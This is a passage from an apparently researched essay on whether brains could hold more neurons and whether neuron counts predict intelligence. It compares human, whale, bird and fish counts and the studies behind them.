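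The measure also doesn't point to a limit on brains in general. Dicke and Roth say that crows and parrots have small, very densely packed neurons, and suggest that this explains why such small brains support such high intelligence. They note that the part of the bird pallium that handles planning and control is built quite differently from mammalian cortex, and conclude that very different architectures may support high intelligence. Chappell suggests that dense packing may also speed up communication in bird brains. By Dicke and Roth's account, a brain with neurons packed more tightly than a primate's would have a higher capacity for its size.

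Dicke and Roth also repeat the claim that the human brain is 20 to 30 per cent below its optimum. They cite Hofman, who takes the figure from Cochrane and colleagues, so neither is a separate confirmation.

### Noise in the thinnest axons

Smaller neurons and axons would shorten the distances in the brain, but Fox's article in Scientific American explains why this has a limit too. Neurons produce electrical signals using ion channels, tiny valves in the cell's membrane that let charged atoms through. Heat makes the channels open and close at random. Stiffer channels would be more reliable but would take more energy to open, so neurons use channels that open easily, and many of them, to average out the errors.

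A thinner axon has fewer channels, so their random openings average out less well. Castelvecchi explains in *Faster, Smaller, Better* that a channel that opens by accident in an ordinary axon closes again before it does any harm, but in a very thin axon it can set off a false signal that travels down the axon. Simon Laughlin, a neuroscientist at Cambridge, and colleagues calculated that axons become unusable at diameters of about 150 to 200 nanometres. The thinnest axons in the brain probably already produce about six false signals a second, and slightly thinner ones would produce more than 100. Laughlin concludes that axons in cortical grey matter are close to the physical limit on thinness.

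This is the most convincing argument for a hard limit, because it follows from the physics of ion channels and applies to every animal that uses them. But it limits only the thinnest axons, and a neuron also has a cell body, dendrites and often a much thicker main axon. *Of mice and men*, a comparison of human and mouse brain tissue, gives about 137,600 neurons per cubic millimetre in the mouse's temporal cortex and 25,700 in the human one. Mouse neurons are subject to the same noise, so noise alone can't explain why human cortex has about a fifth of the mouse's density. Parrots and songbirds also pack their neurons more tightly than primates do, despite the same physical constraint.

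Packing human neurons as tightly as a mouse's would probably have drawbacks. *Of mice and men* also found that certain human neurons have many more dendritic branches than their mouse counterparts, and that human tissue forms more complex networks despite the wider spacing. Some of the space between human neurons may therefore be useful, so low density may not be simply a defect of large brains. The possible gain from denser packing is also harder to estimate, since smaller neurons may be less capable.

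Roth also argues more broadly that neural circuits have little room for improvement. The brains of honeybees, octopuses, crows and intelligent mammals look very different, but he finds the same basic arrangement in their circuits for vision, smell, navigation and memory of events. He told Fox that when evolution arrives at the same solution several times, the solution may be mature. It could equally be the easiest solution to reach from simple beginnings. A shared arrangement also doesn't show how many such circuits a brain can hold, which is the quantity in dispute.

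### Rare changes in the scaling rules

Kverková and colleagues found only four major shifts in the relation between neuron number and brain mass in over 300 million years, which was plenty of time for a better arrangement to evolve. They infer that the relation is strongly constrained. The developmental neurobiologist Heinrich Reichert offers a possible explanation. Evolution has to modify parts that have existed for half a billion years rather than start from scratch, and a change that disturbs the development of the whole brain is likely to do harm.

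The rarity of large shifts alone doesn't identify the constraint. Kverková and colleagues propose that the shifts at the origin of mammals and birds became possible when these animals began to produce their own body heat. Since they already had to eat much more, extra neurons increased their food needs by a smaller proportion. If that is right, the limit in reptiles was the food needed to support more neurons, and a change in the animals' way of life removed it. A similar limit, unrelated to white matter or noise, could have applied to mammals too.

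Primates also look less constrained than other groups. Kverková and colleagues measured how quickly species drift away from their group's typical number of neurons for a given body size, and found that primates do so fastest. They interpret this as a sign of relaxed constraints or strong selection. Either explanation fits poorly with the idea that the primate line was stuck, although primates may simply have been using up the room that remained.

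The rarity of shifts to a new scaling rule is evidence mainly against the claim that a mammal could easily have evolved a denser brain. It is much weaker evidence against growth under an existing rule, because an ape that doubles its neurons under the primate rule needs no shift.

### A ceiling or slower gains

Hofman's model and the one by Cochrane and colleagues both predict that a primate brain larger than about two to three times the human volume would work no better than a smaller one. Both assume a fixed design, so they don't predict what a brain with shorter wiring or smaller neurons could do. The evidence behind them, such as the growth of white matter and longer signal delays, shows only that returns diminish as brains grow. Inferring a maximum from it requires extrapolating well beyond any living primate.

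Laughlin's work on noise supplies the firmest physical limit, but he doubts that brain function has a hard limit comparable to the speed of light. He expects diminishing returns. These could stop brains from evolving to a larger size before the peak of any curve like Hofman's, once the benefit of an extra neuron no longer justified the food it used. An animal's food supply would then help determine where growth stops. Brains with the same primate design could settle at 400 grams in a forest ape and 1.4 kilograms in a better-fed hominin, both below the size at which more neurons would be useless.

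## Whether the largest counts can be trusted

Humans have by far the largest primate brain, and whales have the largest brains of any mammal. If the human count is too high, neuron density may already be falling in the largest primate brains. If the highest whale counts are right, some whales have more than twice as many cortical neurons as humans, so the human total is not the limit for mammals.

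### Four men and five women

The figure of 86 billion comes from the four men's brains that Azevedo and colleagues counted in 2009. They published the average, the standard deviation and the range, but not the four separate totals. Goriely, a mathematician at Oxford, worked these out from the published figures as 78.8, 79.7, 90.3 and 95.4 billion. Goriely then used the standard formula for a 95 per cent confidence interval to estimate the average for men in general:

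$$86.1 \pm 3.182 \times \frac{8.1}{\sqrt{4}} \approx 73 \text{ to } 99 \text{ billion}$$

Here 8.1 is the standard deviation in billions, and 3.182 is the multiplier for a sample of four.

In 2013 Roberto Lent's group published neuron counts, made with the same method, for five women aged 71 to 84 with no cognitive impairment. The counts ranged from 62.1 to 72.1 billion and averaged 67.3 billion, with a confidence interval from 61.5 to 73.1 billion. The highest count among the women was below the lowest among the men. If men and women had the same average, samples this small would differ this much only about once in a hundred tries.

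Goriely considers several explanations for the difference between the two samples and finds none satisfactory. The women's brains were lighter, averaging 1,291 grams against the men's 1,509. If neurons rose in proportion to mass, the women's count would be 78.6 billion at the men's average mass. But among the five women, heavier brains did not have more neurons. The lightest, at 1,014 grams, had 72 billion, and one of 1,386 grams had 62.1 billion. The women were also older, but neuroscientists now think that normal ageing removes few cortical neurons. The researchers may also have dissected or preserved the tissue differently. Sex, age and brain mass all differ between the two samples, and nine brains are too few to separate their effects. Goriely concludes that the average could be anywhere between 61 and 99 billion, and that the 86 billion figure is a weak basis for scaling laws.

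Lent replied in the same journal that 86 billion is still a well-founded estimate, but stressed how difficult it is to work with postmortem human brains and recommended using the number with caution. Christopher von Bartheld, a neuroscientist who has reviewed the history of cell counting, also replied in *Brain* in 2025. According to the blog post *86 Billion Neurons in the Human Brain Explain Our Human Nature* (2026), von Bartheld agreed that no single number fits every person but defended rough estimates and ranges. Neither point conflicts much with Goriely's arithmetic. The disagreement is mostly about whether "around 86 billion" is a fair summary of such a wide range.

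Counts from tissue slices offer a partial check. *Stereological estimation of total cell numbers* reports counts for the cerebrum (the brain without the cerebellum and brainstem) in four Danes aged 62 to 71. These counts were in the lower part of the normal range, and the Brazilian men's count without the cerebellum also fell within that range. But most human neurons are in the cerebellum, so this comparison does little to confirm the total.

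### How far the human point could move

The women's lower count matters less for the primate rule than it may seem, because their brains were also lighter. The table compares both averages with two versions of the rule. The 2007 version used no human brains, while the 2025 compilation's version includes the four men.

| Sample | Average mass (g) | Neurons counted (billions) | 2007 rule (billions) | 2025 compilation (billions) |
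|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four men | 1,509 | 86.1 | 93.8 | 80.8 |
| Five women | 1,291 | 67.3 | 81.0 | 70.4 |

The 2007 rule is the fairer test. The men are 8 per cent below its prediction, with a confidence interval from 22 per cent below to 6 per cent above, and the women are 17 per cent below, with an interval from 24 to 10 per cent below. Under the newer rule, the men are 7 per cent above the prediction and the women 4 per cent below.

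The choice of sample also changes the slope for the largest primate brains. From a brain the size of a baboon's to the human average, the exponent is about 1.10 using the men's counts and 1.16 using the women's. Both values are within the published confidence interval for primates. The women's counts suggest that neuron density falls somewhat faster in large primate brains, but humans are still far from the other mammals. Even the lowest of the nine counts, 62.1 billion, is 2.3 times what the non-primate rule gives for a brain of that mass.

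The claim that humans are on the primate line is therefore accurate to within about 25%. That is precise enough to show that large primate brains have far more neurons per gram than the brains of other large mammals, but not to detect a slight bend in the line. Even an exact count wouldn't test the wiring models, because they predict that extra neurons would become less useful, not that they would be missing.

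### Whale counts from tissue slices

Eriksen and Pakkenberg, both stereologists, estimated in 2007 that the minke whale has 12.8 billion cortical neurons. In *Quantitative relationships in delphinid neocortex* (2014), Mortensen, Pakkenberg and colleagues reported an average of 37.2 billion in ten long-finned pilot whales, which are large dolphins, with a range of 29.1 to 46.3 billion. The average is almost twice the stereological estimate for humans.

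Ridgway, Brownson and colleagues (2019), in *Higher neuron densities in the cerebral cortex and larger cerebellums*, reported an even higher total for the killer whale. They found an average of 16,270 neurons per cubic millimetre of grey matter, which made up 44 per cent of a 6,215-gram brain. These figures imply about 43 billion cortical neurons.

The isotropic fractionator leads to much lower expectations. *Cellular scaling rules for the brain of Artiodactyla* proposed that whales, which descend from hoofed mammals, follow the hoofed mammals' scaling rules. Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues use the formula

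$$N_{\text{cortex}} = e^{17.052}\,M_{\text{brain}}^{0.600}$$

with brain mass in grams. In the table, the prediction for the long-finned pilot whale applies this formula to the average brain in the Copenhagen sample, 3,608 grams. The others are published.

| Species | Stereology (billions) | Predicted from hoofed mammals (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| Minke whale | 12.8 | 2.9 |
| Harbour porpoise | 14.9 | 2.2 |
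| Long-finned pilot whale | 37.2 | about 3.5 |
| Killer whale | about 43 | 4.7 |

If the higher figures are right, either pilot whales and killer whales are cleverer than humans or cortical neuron count is a poor guide to intelligence. Mortensen and colleagues favour the second explanation. The abilities of pilot whales are unknown, because most experiments on dolphin cognition have used captive bottlenose dolphins. The higher counts would also show that a non-primate mammal can have more cortical neurons than humans, which would be strong evidence that neuron numbers could still rise.

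A whale neuron might also do less than a primate one. Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues cite evidence that the minke whale's cortical neurons have shorter dendrites, with fewer branches and contact points, than a giraffe's. All of the whale's cortical neurons also contain a protein associated with heat production, compared with only about 35 per cent in hoofed mammals. Some of a whale neuron's energy may therefore go into keeping the brain warm in cold water. Ridgway and colleagues warn that differences in how researchers preserved the tissue could exaggerate the contrast in shape.

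### One minke whale

To test the prediction, Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues obtained the brain of an adult male minke whale during Iceland's whaling season. They counted the neurons in every part of the right half, including its 148 blocks of cortex, and doubled the totals to estimate the whole brain.

The minke whale's cortex weighed 2,052 grams and had 3.2 billion neurons. The non-primate rule predicts 3.4 billion for a cortex of that mass, and the primate rule predicts 35.9 billion. The cerebellum had another 54.2 billion, or 17 for each neuron in the cortex, about four times the usual ratio for mammals. If the number of cortical neurons is a good guide to intelligence, the minke whale falls between monkeys and great apes.

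Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues attribute the earlier figure of 12.8 billion to undersampling. Eriksen and Pakkenberg examined 12 or 13 of more than 3,000 slices and counted at most 215 neurons per brain. If each slice had about 20 counting frames, the 240 to 260 frames would have contained fewer than one neuron each on average. Density also varies across the cortex, from 1,177 to 4,510 neurons per milligram in the blocks of grey matter, so a few badly placed frames could distort the total. Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues argue that the same frames would have been enough to count glial cells properly, because glial cells are much more common than neurons.

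### Why undersampling is not enough

Small samples make estimates vary more, but they don't push them all in the same direction. A count of 215 neurons has a chance error of about 7 per cent, plus the error from the choice of sites. Even if every frame had been placed in tissue as dense as the densest block that Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues found, the estimate would have been about 5 billion.

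Mortensen and colleagues counted an average of 198 neurons per pilot whale, using frames of 4,500 square micrometres, 20 micrometres deep. At the density they report, each frame would contain about 2.8 neurons, so they must have used about 71 frames per whale. If the cortex had only 3.5 billion neurons, 71 frames would have contained about 18. They counted at least 145 in each of the ten whales, and chance in placing the frames can't explain that difference. If the prediction of 3.5 billion is right, some consistent error must have raised all ten counts.

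The glial counts suggest an error in the pilot whale data. Mortensen and colleagues found 105,000 glial cells per cubic millimetre of pilot whale grey matter, while Ridgway and colleagues found 27,000 to 42,000 in four other toothed whales, including the killer whale. The minke whale's grey matter had about 42,000 non-neuronal cells per milligram, and a milligram of tissue takes up nearly a cubic millimetre. The pilot whale's glial density is therefore two and a half to four times that of the other species. If the same error inflated its neuron count, the true number would be roughly 10 to 15 billion, which is below the human number but above that of any other ape.

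The minke whale may show the same pattern. Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues point out that the earlier study's 98 billion glial cells roughly match their own 133 billion non-neuronal cells, after excluding the third that they think line blood vessels. But their total includes the white matter, and the Copenhagen group's pilot whale counts covered only grey matter. If the minke count did too, it should be compared with the 47 billion non-neuronal cells in the grey matter, or about 32 billion without the blood vessel cells. The stereological count would then be three times too high for glial cells and almost five times too high for neurons. An error that affected all cells, such as tissue shrinking more than the researchers thought, would explain most of the gap.

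The fractionator count could also be wrong, because neurons make up only about 5 per cent of the cells in the minke whale's grey matter. A typical sample of 500 nuclei would contain about 27 neurons, so mislabelling a few nuclei in every hundred would change the count severalfold. The two estimates differ by 9.6 billion neurons. If the antibody had missed that many, they would make up only 7 per cent of the cortex's non-neuronal count and be easy to overlook. The rest of the brain had about 60 per cent fewer neurons than predicted, which could mean the labelling was weak. Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues suggest instead that whales need fewer neurons there because they have no limbs.

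The lower figure is still the more credible one for the minke whale. The cortical count was within 10 per cent of a prediction made in advance, which would be unlikely if the antibody had failed. The non-neuronal counts also match those of other mammals, so the method probably didn't destroy many nuclei. But the figure comes from one half of one brain. Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues acknowledge that the animal might be unrepresentative, but argue that normal differences between individuals are too small to explain a fourfold gap. They are right about individual variation, though a second animal would also test whether the antibody worked.

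### Dolphins and other toothed whales

The minke is a baleen whale, while the highest counts come from toothed whales of the dolphin family. The two groups separated about 30 million years ago. Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues extend their result to toothed whales because the two groups' brains have a broadly similar structure, but they call this a working assumption.

Ridgway and colleagues give a reason to doubt that a scaling rule taken from hoofed mammals works for dolphins. A killer whale's brain is three times as heavy as a Cuvier's beaked whale's, yet its cortex has more neurons per cubic millimetre, about 16,300 against 11,300. If dolphins departed from the shared scaling rule as primates did, the hoofed-mammal rule would underestimate their neurons. But the other members of the dolphin family that Ridgway and colleagues examined had denser cortex than the killer whale, so neuron density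 does seem to fall with size within the family.

The evidence for the largest counts is thin. The counts date from the 1980s and cover only four sites, two in each hemisphere, in areas for hearing and movement. The average density was calculated as if all six layers were equally thick, although the outermost layer is thick and almost empty. If that layer made up a third of the cortex, the killer whale's average would drop to about 13,100 neurons per cubic millimetre and its total to about 35 billion, which is still more than seven times the predicted 4.7 billion.

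The predictions constrain very large brains only loosely, as an old neuron count in the fin whale shows. The neurochemist Donald Tower counted 6,500 to 7,000 neurons per milligram through the full depth of its cortex. Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues accept this density as compatible with their rule because it falls within the range they expect for individual species. But if a fin whale's brain, which weighs about 7,100 grams, has the same share of grey matter as a minke's, Tower's density implies about 20 billion cortical neurons, while the prediction from brain mass is 5.2 billion. The rule is therefore compatible with a fin whale having fewer cortical neurons than a gorilla or more than a human.

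The only fractionator count of a toothed whale's cortex is also far above its prediction. In a 2018 dissertation at the Federal University of Rio de Janeiro, Avelino-de-Souza reported 11.8 billion cortical neurons in a short-finned pilot whale, against a predicted 3.0 billion. The 2025 paper gives only the prediction for this species. Herculano-Houzel explained the doubt about the count in an email reproduced in the blog post *Do the Large Cetacean Brains Deny the "Human Advantage" in the Cerebral Cortex?* (2026). By her recollection, the brain had been in fixative for a very long time and its nuclei glowed under the microscope without any label, so the researchers could count the nuclei but couldn't be certain which belonged to neurons.

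That is a good reason to distrust the number, since wrongly labelling a few per cent of the nuclei could quadruple it. But it is not evidence for 3 billion, and an unreliable count from a preserved brain leaves the question open. Herculano-Houzel's group has a better-preserved brain from a beluga, another toothed whale, and plans to count its neurons. The predicted count for a beluga is 2.7 billion. The group also kept the left half of the minke whale's brain intact for work on tissue slices, so stereologists could count its neurons using enough frames and compare the result with the count from the right half.

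## Whether more neurons mean more intelligence

Several researchers think that neuron number predicts ability too loosely for counts alone to show whether there is room for greater intelligence, because nobody can say how much ability a larger count would bring. For example, an exact neuron count for a whale would not show how clever the whale is.

### A dispute about dinosaurs

*Endothermy, neuron counts, and other issues* (Caspar, Gutiérrez‐Ibáñez and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest statement of this view, although its subject is dinosaurs. In 2023 Herculano-Houzel estimated neuron numbers for extinct species from casts of their braincases, and proposed that large meat-eaters such as *Tyrannosaurus rex* shared important mental abilities with monkeys and apes. Caspar's group rejected this in 2024, and their 2025 paper replies to criticism from Jensen and colleagues that same year. We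 cannot test the cognition of a tyrannosaur or of a primate with more neurons than a human, so we would have to use neuron counts in place of behaviour.

Caspar and colleagues treat neuron number as one of many influences on ability, and say the correlation is too noisy for anyone to infer behaviour from a count. Jensen and colleagues call forebrain neuron counts the "best available brain-based proxy" for cognitive performance in birds and mammals. By Caspar's account, both groups think that neuron estimates for dinosaurs are too vague to show how clever the animals were. They disagree about the evidence from living animals. Jensen and colleagues cite 16 articles in support of the link, but Caspar and colleagues point out that none of the 16 deals with neuron counts directly. Most of them emphasize the size of the brain or its parts relative to something else.

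The sceptics have had trouble with counts too. Barron and Mourmourakis argued in 2024 that neuron number may not be a decisive predictor of ability, but Caspar and colleagues object to the method used to reconstruct many of the paper's counts. Caspar and colleagues also withdrew their own argument that whales have more cortical neurons than humans without being cleverer, after the new minke whale count. Barton and Barrett (2025) go further than either group in *Embodied cognitive evolution and the limits of convergence*, doubting that intelligence is a single quantity that any count could predict.

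Part of the dispute concerns the proposal by Kverková and colleagues that warm blood supplied the energy for extra neurons when birds and mammals originated. Jensen and colleagues rely on a similar hypothesis, that warm-blooded animals evolved larger, denser brains because they had to find much more food. Caspar and colleagues looked at nine extinct groups with evidence of warm blood, leaving out the lineages closest to birds and mammals. In seven, casts of the braincase show no marked change towards the size or shape of a modern bird's or mammal's brain. The fossil evidence for warm blood is uncertain, but if most of it is right, having more energy was not enough to make brains grow.

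### Feeding innovations in wild birds

The best direct evidence for a link comes from birds. Sol and colleagues (2022) is the only study Caspar and colleagues know of that combines real neuron counts with statistics that account for the relatedness of species. Sol's group compared neuron counts for 111 species from 24 families with how often each species had done something new to get food in the wild. They used more than 4,400 reports of such behaviour from 204 ornithology journals published between 1960 and 2020. A report qualified only if the observer described the behaviour in terms such as "novel" or "unusual".

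Common and well-studied birds appear in journals more often, whatever their abilities. Sol and colleagues therefore adjusted for the number of papers on each species, the size of its range, and whether it migrates or lives in cities or on islands. They left out owls, which are hard to watch at night, so the sample fell to 99 species.

Species with more neurons innovated more, even when the model included body mass, and especially by inventing new techniques rather than trying new foods. The number of neurons in the pallium predicted innovation better than the number in the brainstem, as expected if innovation depends mostly on the pallium. Species with more densely packed neurons innovated less, probably because the densest bird brains are also the smallest. Dense packing therefore seems to help a bird only by fitting more neurons into a brain small enough for it to carry.

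The method avoids the problem of designing a fair laboratory test, but it covers only one kind of behaviour, and only what birdwatchers notice. It also stops at about three billion neurons, the most anyone has counted in a bird. Caspar and colleagues accept the result and say that researchers still have to show whether it applies to other animals or abilities.

### Crows and ostriches

If neurons matter mainly in the parts of the brain that combine information, a count of the whole pallium could mislead. Ströckens, Neves and colleagues (2022) tested this in *High associative neuron numbers could drive cognitive performance in corvid species*. They counted the neurons in separate areas of one hemisphere in four brains from each of six species. Two of these areas, the mesopallium and the nidopallium, are mostly associative, meaning they work on information that other areas have already processed.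 The hyperpallium handles mainly vision and other senses.

The ostrich was the important comparison because it has the largest brain of any bird but is not known for intelligence. The counts are for one hemisphere.

| Species | Telencephalon (g) | Pallial neurons (millions) | Associative areas (millions) | Hyperpallium (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pigeon | 0.4 | 40 | 31 | 5 |
| Chicken | 0.5 | 62 | 46 | 9 |
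| Ostrich | 8.2 | 208 | 124 | 61 |
| Hooded crow | 2.7 | 302 | 238 | 50 |
| Carrion crow | 2.5 | 336 | 272 | 49 |
| Rook | 2.4 | 409 | 330 | 63 |

The crows' telencephalon is less than a third as heavy as the ostrich's but has about two to three times as many associative neurons. The ostrich and the crows have roughly the same number of neurons in the hyperpallium. With four birds per species, the difference in the whole pallium was statistically reliable only for the rook, so neuron counts in the associative areas separate crows from ostriches more clearly than the pallial total does.

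Ströckens and colleagues didn't test any behaviour. Other laboratories have tested crows extensively, but nobody has run cognitive experiments on ostriches. Ostriches rank low because none of the 2,608 reports in a collection of innovations by 1,018 bird species involves an ostrich. An animal that grazes on open ground may have little reason to invent feeding techniques, so the absence of reports is weak evidence about the ostrich's abilities.

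The measure also works less well between birds and mammals. Ströckens and colleagues compare the crows' associative areas with the prefrontal cortex, the region at the front of the mammalian brain that they treat as associative. The prefrontal cortex has 68 million neurons per hemisphere in a rhesus monkey, 115 million in a baboon and, by their estimate, fewer than 300 million in a chimpanzee. They estimate that it holds about 8 per cent of cortical neurons in primates, including humans, which gives a human about 650 million per hemisphere. By this comparison, a rook has more associative neurons than a chimpanzee and half as many as a human. The areas are probably not equivalent, because the prefrontal cortex is only one of the mammalian association areas, while the two bird areas make up most of the pallium.

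### Ravens, apes and pigeons in the same tests

Researchers can avoid matching brain areas by giving different species the same tests. In *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills*, Pika, Sima and colleagues (2020) tested eight hand-raised ravens at 4, 8, 12 and 16 months of age, though one bird stopped taking part during the second round. The researchers adapted tasks that others had given to chimpanzees and orangutans. In one, an experimenter hid food under one of three cups, swapped the cups around and let the bird peck at one. In others, the bird had to choose the larger of two amounts of food, or work out from a rattle which of two cups was full. The social tasks tested whether the bird could follow a person's gaze or use a pointing finger to find food.

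The ravens did about as well as the apes at judging quantities and at working out what the experimenter was trying to do. They did slightly worse on tasks about causes and communication, and clearly worse on spatial tasks. They scored as well at four months old as at sixteen months.

A bird's upbringing seems to affect these scores a great deal. Krasheninnikova and colleagues gave similar tasks to four parrot species, which scored at chance on most of them, although parrots do well in many other experiments. The ravens worked with experimenters who had raised them, but the parrots did not, and Pika and colleagues suggest that this may explain the difference. They also warn that the tasks come from research on humans and apes, and that some measure only the beginnings of the skill they are named after. For example, a bird can follow a gaze without understanding another mind.

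A more serious problem is that the tasks barely separate monkeys from apes. Long-tailed macaques and baboons scored about as well as the two ape species on most of them, although a baboon has less than half as many cortical neurons as a chimpanzee. Ravens have about 1.2 billion pallial neurons and chimpanzees 7.4 billion (Güntürkün, Ströckens and colleagues, 2017, *Apes, feathered apes, and pigeons*). Tests on which scores vary so little despite a sixfold difference in neurons are poor evidence that neurons matter. They do show that neuron number is a better guide than brain weight, which differs far more between ravens and chimpanzees.

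Güntürkün and colleagues extend the comparison to pigeons, which have about a seventeenth as many pallial neurons as ravens. They review five abilities tested in similar ways in pigeons, crows or their relatives, and primates. Pigeons matched monkeys on three. They remembered coloured squares slightly better than monkeys did. After learning to put pictures of one to four items in order, they could also order larger numbers, such as seven and nine. They learned to tell four-letter English words from nonsense strings, and did as well as monkeys at classifying words they had never seen.

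Pigeons and their relatives did worse on the other two. Ring doves lose track of an object when someone moves it through several hiding places, while apes, crows and parrots can follow it. In mirror tests, chimpanzees, orangutans and a few magpies touch a mark that they can see only in their reflection. Monkeys and pigeons can learn to do the same for a reward, but only the monkeys then use mirrors for their own purposes.

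Güntürkün and colleagues conclude that neuron number poorly predicts whether an animal can master a task. They think it better predicts how quickly the animal learns and how well it applies a rule to a new situation. Pigeons needed far more training than monkeys to order numbers, and more examples than crows to learn an abstract rule. Many experiments miss this difference because they record only the final score. If they are right, the tests on which ravens match chimpanzees may not measure much of what the chimpanzee's extra neurons do.

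### Parrots and monkeys matched by neuron number

AI Impacts tried to compare birds and monkeys without laboratory tests. Tegan McCaslin chose two parrot species and two monkey species, pairing those with similar neuron counts. The grey parrot and the owl monkey have about 1.5 billion neurons each, and the blue-and-yellow macaw and the squirrel monkey have a little over three billion each. McCaslin collected reports of how these animals and their close relatives behave in the wild and wrote summaries that concealed, where possible, whether the animal was a bird or a monkey. Raters then scored how cognitively complex each behaviour seemed and how much each type of behaviour reveals about intelligence.

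The published summary gives 83 raters, which matches the six people, including McCaslin, who took a longer pilot version plus the 77 online workers who took the final one. Another 27 workers took the final version, but AI Impacts excluded them because they had misunderstood the instructions. The raters scored the two animals with more neurons above the two with fewer, and did not consistently favour birds or monkeys. For each kind of brain, the table shows how much higher the online workers scored the animal with twice as many neurons.

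| Behaviour | Squirrel monkey compared with owl monkey | Macaw compared with grey parrot |
|---|---|---|
| Tool use | +3.7 | +3.6 |
| Navigation and shelter | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Social life | +0.6 | +0.5 |
| Care of young | not measured | −0.4 |

Only the differences in tool use are statistically significant. Some of the others favor the species with more neurons, and some favor the species with fewer. The advantage of having more neurons therefore comes entirely from tool use. McCaslin found no reports of wild owl monkeys or grey parrots using tools, but grey parrots do use them in captivity. Researchers have also observed wild grey parrots less than wild squirrel monkeys, so the parrots' score may partly reflect limited observation.

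The match between birds and monkeys is also ambiguous. The animals have equal numbers of neurons in the whole brain, but parrots have on average 55 per cent of their neurons in the pallium and primates about 19 per cent. At those averages, the macaw would have nearly three times as many pallial neurons as the squirrel monkey. If intelligence depends on pallial neurons, equal ratings would mean that each of the macaw's contributes less, or that the raters couldn't detect a threefold difference. McCaslin describes the method as noisy and unvalidated, and four species are too few to choose between these explanations.

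### What body size explains

Caspar and colleagues object more broadly that large animals have more neurons simply because they are large. They fitted forebrain neuron number against body mass, allowing for how closely the species are related, and calculated how much of the variation in neuron number body mass accounts for.

| Group | Share of variation in forebrain neuron number that body mass explains |
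|---|---|
| All mammals | 78 to 82% |
| Primates | about 90% |
| All birds | 60% |
| Parrots and songbirds | about 88% |

They add that even humans and ravens have about as many neurons as their group's rule predicts for their weight. A large body may need more neurons to sense and move it, including some in the forebrain. If so, a high count in a large animal would not be a sign of unusual intelligence. They cite the southern elephant seal as an extreme case of differences within one species. The male's brain averages 1,431 grams and the female's 899, a gap that probably has much more to do with the males' huge bodies than with intelligence.

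These percentages leave more room for differences in ability than they seem to. The analysis uses logarithms, because neuron numbers vary so widely. If *s* is the standard deviation of log neuron number in a group, the spread that remains after accounting for body mass is roughly

$$s_{\text{left}} = s\sqrt{1-R^{2}}$$

where *R*<sup>2</sup> is the share that body mass explains. Suppose *s* is 0.7 in base-10 logarithms, so that a typical species has five times as many neurons as the group's average or a fifth as many. With 90 per cent explained, *s*<sub>left</sub> is 0.22, and species of the same weight still typically differ from the rule by a factor of 1.7. With 60 per cent explained, the factor is 2.8.

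Humans have roughly twice as many cortical neurons as gorillas, although gorillas weigh more. Body mass can explain 90 per cent of the variation in neuron number across primates and still leave differences of about this size. Because this twofold difference goes with a very large difference in ability, body mass can predict neuron number well across primates but explain little about why one ape is cleverer than another.

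It is harder to tell whether neurons predict ability better than body mass does. The 2013 review *Reconsidering the evolution of brain, cognition, and behavior in birds and mammals* reanalysed cognitive scores for primates and found that body size seemed to predict them better than brain size did. The review describes the scores as neither accurate nor comprehensive, and attributes part of the result to adaptations of particular species. In birds, however, the link between neurons and innovation remained when Sol and colleagues included body mass in their analysis.

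Researchers also disagree about whether ability depends on the total number of neurons or on the number beyond what is usual for an animal's body size. Chappell reports that both absolute and relative brain volume predicted birds' scores in the self-control test with transparent tubes, with absolute volume the stronger predictor. Sol and colleagues found that both absolute and relative neuron numbers predict innovation. If ability depends partly on having neurons beyond the usual number for a given body size, a lineage that gains neurons by growing larger all over would gain less intelligence than its total neuron count suggests.

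### Differences within a species

Comparing members of one species removes most of the differences in body, senses and brain design that complicate comparisons between species. If more neurons bring more ability, the effect should also appear within a species.

Guppies provide the clearest evidence, because researchers changed their brains by selective breeding. Over five generations, Kotrschal and colleagues bred guppies for large or small brains relative to their bodies. In several experiments the large-brained females were better at learning numbers and mazes, discriminating between potential mates, avoiding predators and adjusting when a learned rule was reversed. Their eyesight was no sharper, so better vision doesn't explain the results. *Artificial selection on brain size leads to matching changes in overall number of neurons* (Marhounová, Kotrschal and colleagues, 2019) reports neuron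 counts for 53 females from these lines. The large-brained fish had brains about 15 per cent heavier, with 11.9 per cent more neurons at a similar density, and they also had more neurons in the telencephalon.

Selection for brain size may have changed the fish in other ways, such as the number of connections per neuron, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of neuron number. A guppy has only about 4.3 million neurons, roughly a twentieth of a crocodile's count. But the experiment shows that a modest increase in neurons, with no change in neuron density or brain proportions, can accompany better performance on several tasks.

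Evidence from mammals is weaker. Caspar and colleagues cite work by Neves and colleagues in which laboratory mice with more neurons did not perform better. In humans, they describe a moderate link between intelligence and anatomical measures used to estimate neuron number, with marked differences between men and women. Nobody can count a living person's neurons, so the human studies depend on how well these measures track the actual number. Caspar and colleagues call the evidence within species equivocal. The mouse result counts against the view that every extra neuron helps, but neuron numbers vary little within a laboratory strain, so a weak effect would be easy to miss.

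### Small brains that pass difficult tests

Some fish do things that researchers once expected only from animals with large brains. Cleaner wrasses, which eat parasites off other fish, have about 46 million cells in their whole brain and show what researchers interpret as altruism and punishment. Other wrasses carry shellfish to a rock or coral and slam them against it to crack them. According to Barton and Barrett, some fish can also use their reflection to guide behaviour towards their own bodies, which monkeys rarely do without training.

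*Different ways of evolving tool-using brains in teleosts and amniotes* (Estienne, Simion and colleagues, 2024) investigates the source of the wrasses' abilities. The researchers used the isotropic fractionator to count the brain cells of 11 species of fish, but did not count neurons separately. The wrasses' telencephalon made up 24 per cent of the brain's mass, against 15 per cent in the other fish, but didn't contain a significantly larger share of the brain's cells. The extra mass was largely fibres connecting the pallium to the inferior lobe, a structure on the underside of the brain that birds and mammals lack. Estienne and colleagues suggest on anatomical evidence that this lobe contributes to the wrasses' more advanced behaviour, but they did not test what it does.

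Fish have more neurons than their brain weight suggests. A guppy's brain has about 900,000 per milligram, seven times as many as an elephant shrew's. Even so, a wrasse has far fewer neurons in total than any monkey, and it apparently gets some of its abilities from connections between brain regions. Such cases show that a task can be less demanding than it looks, but a monkey's extra neurons may still let it do many more things or learn them faster.

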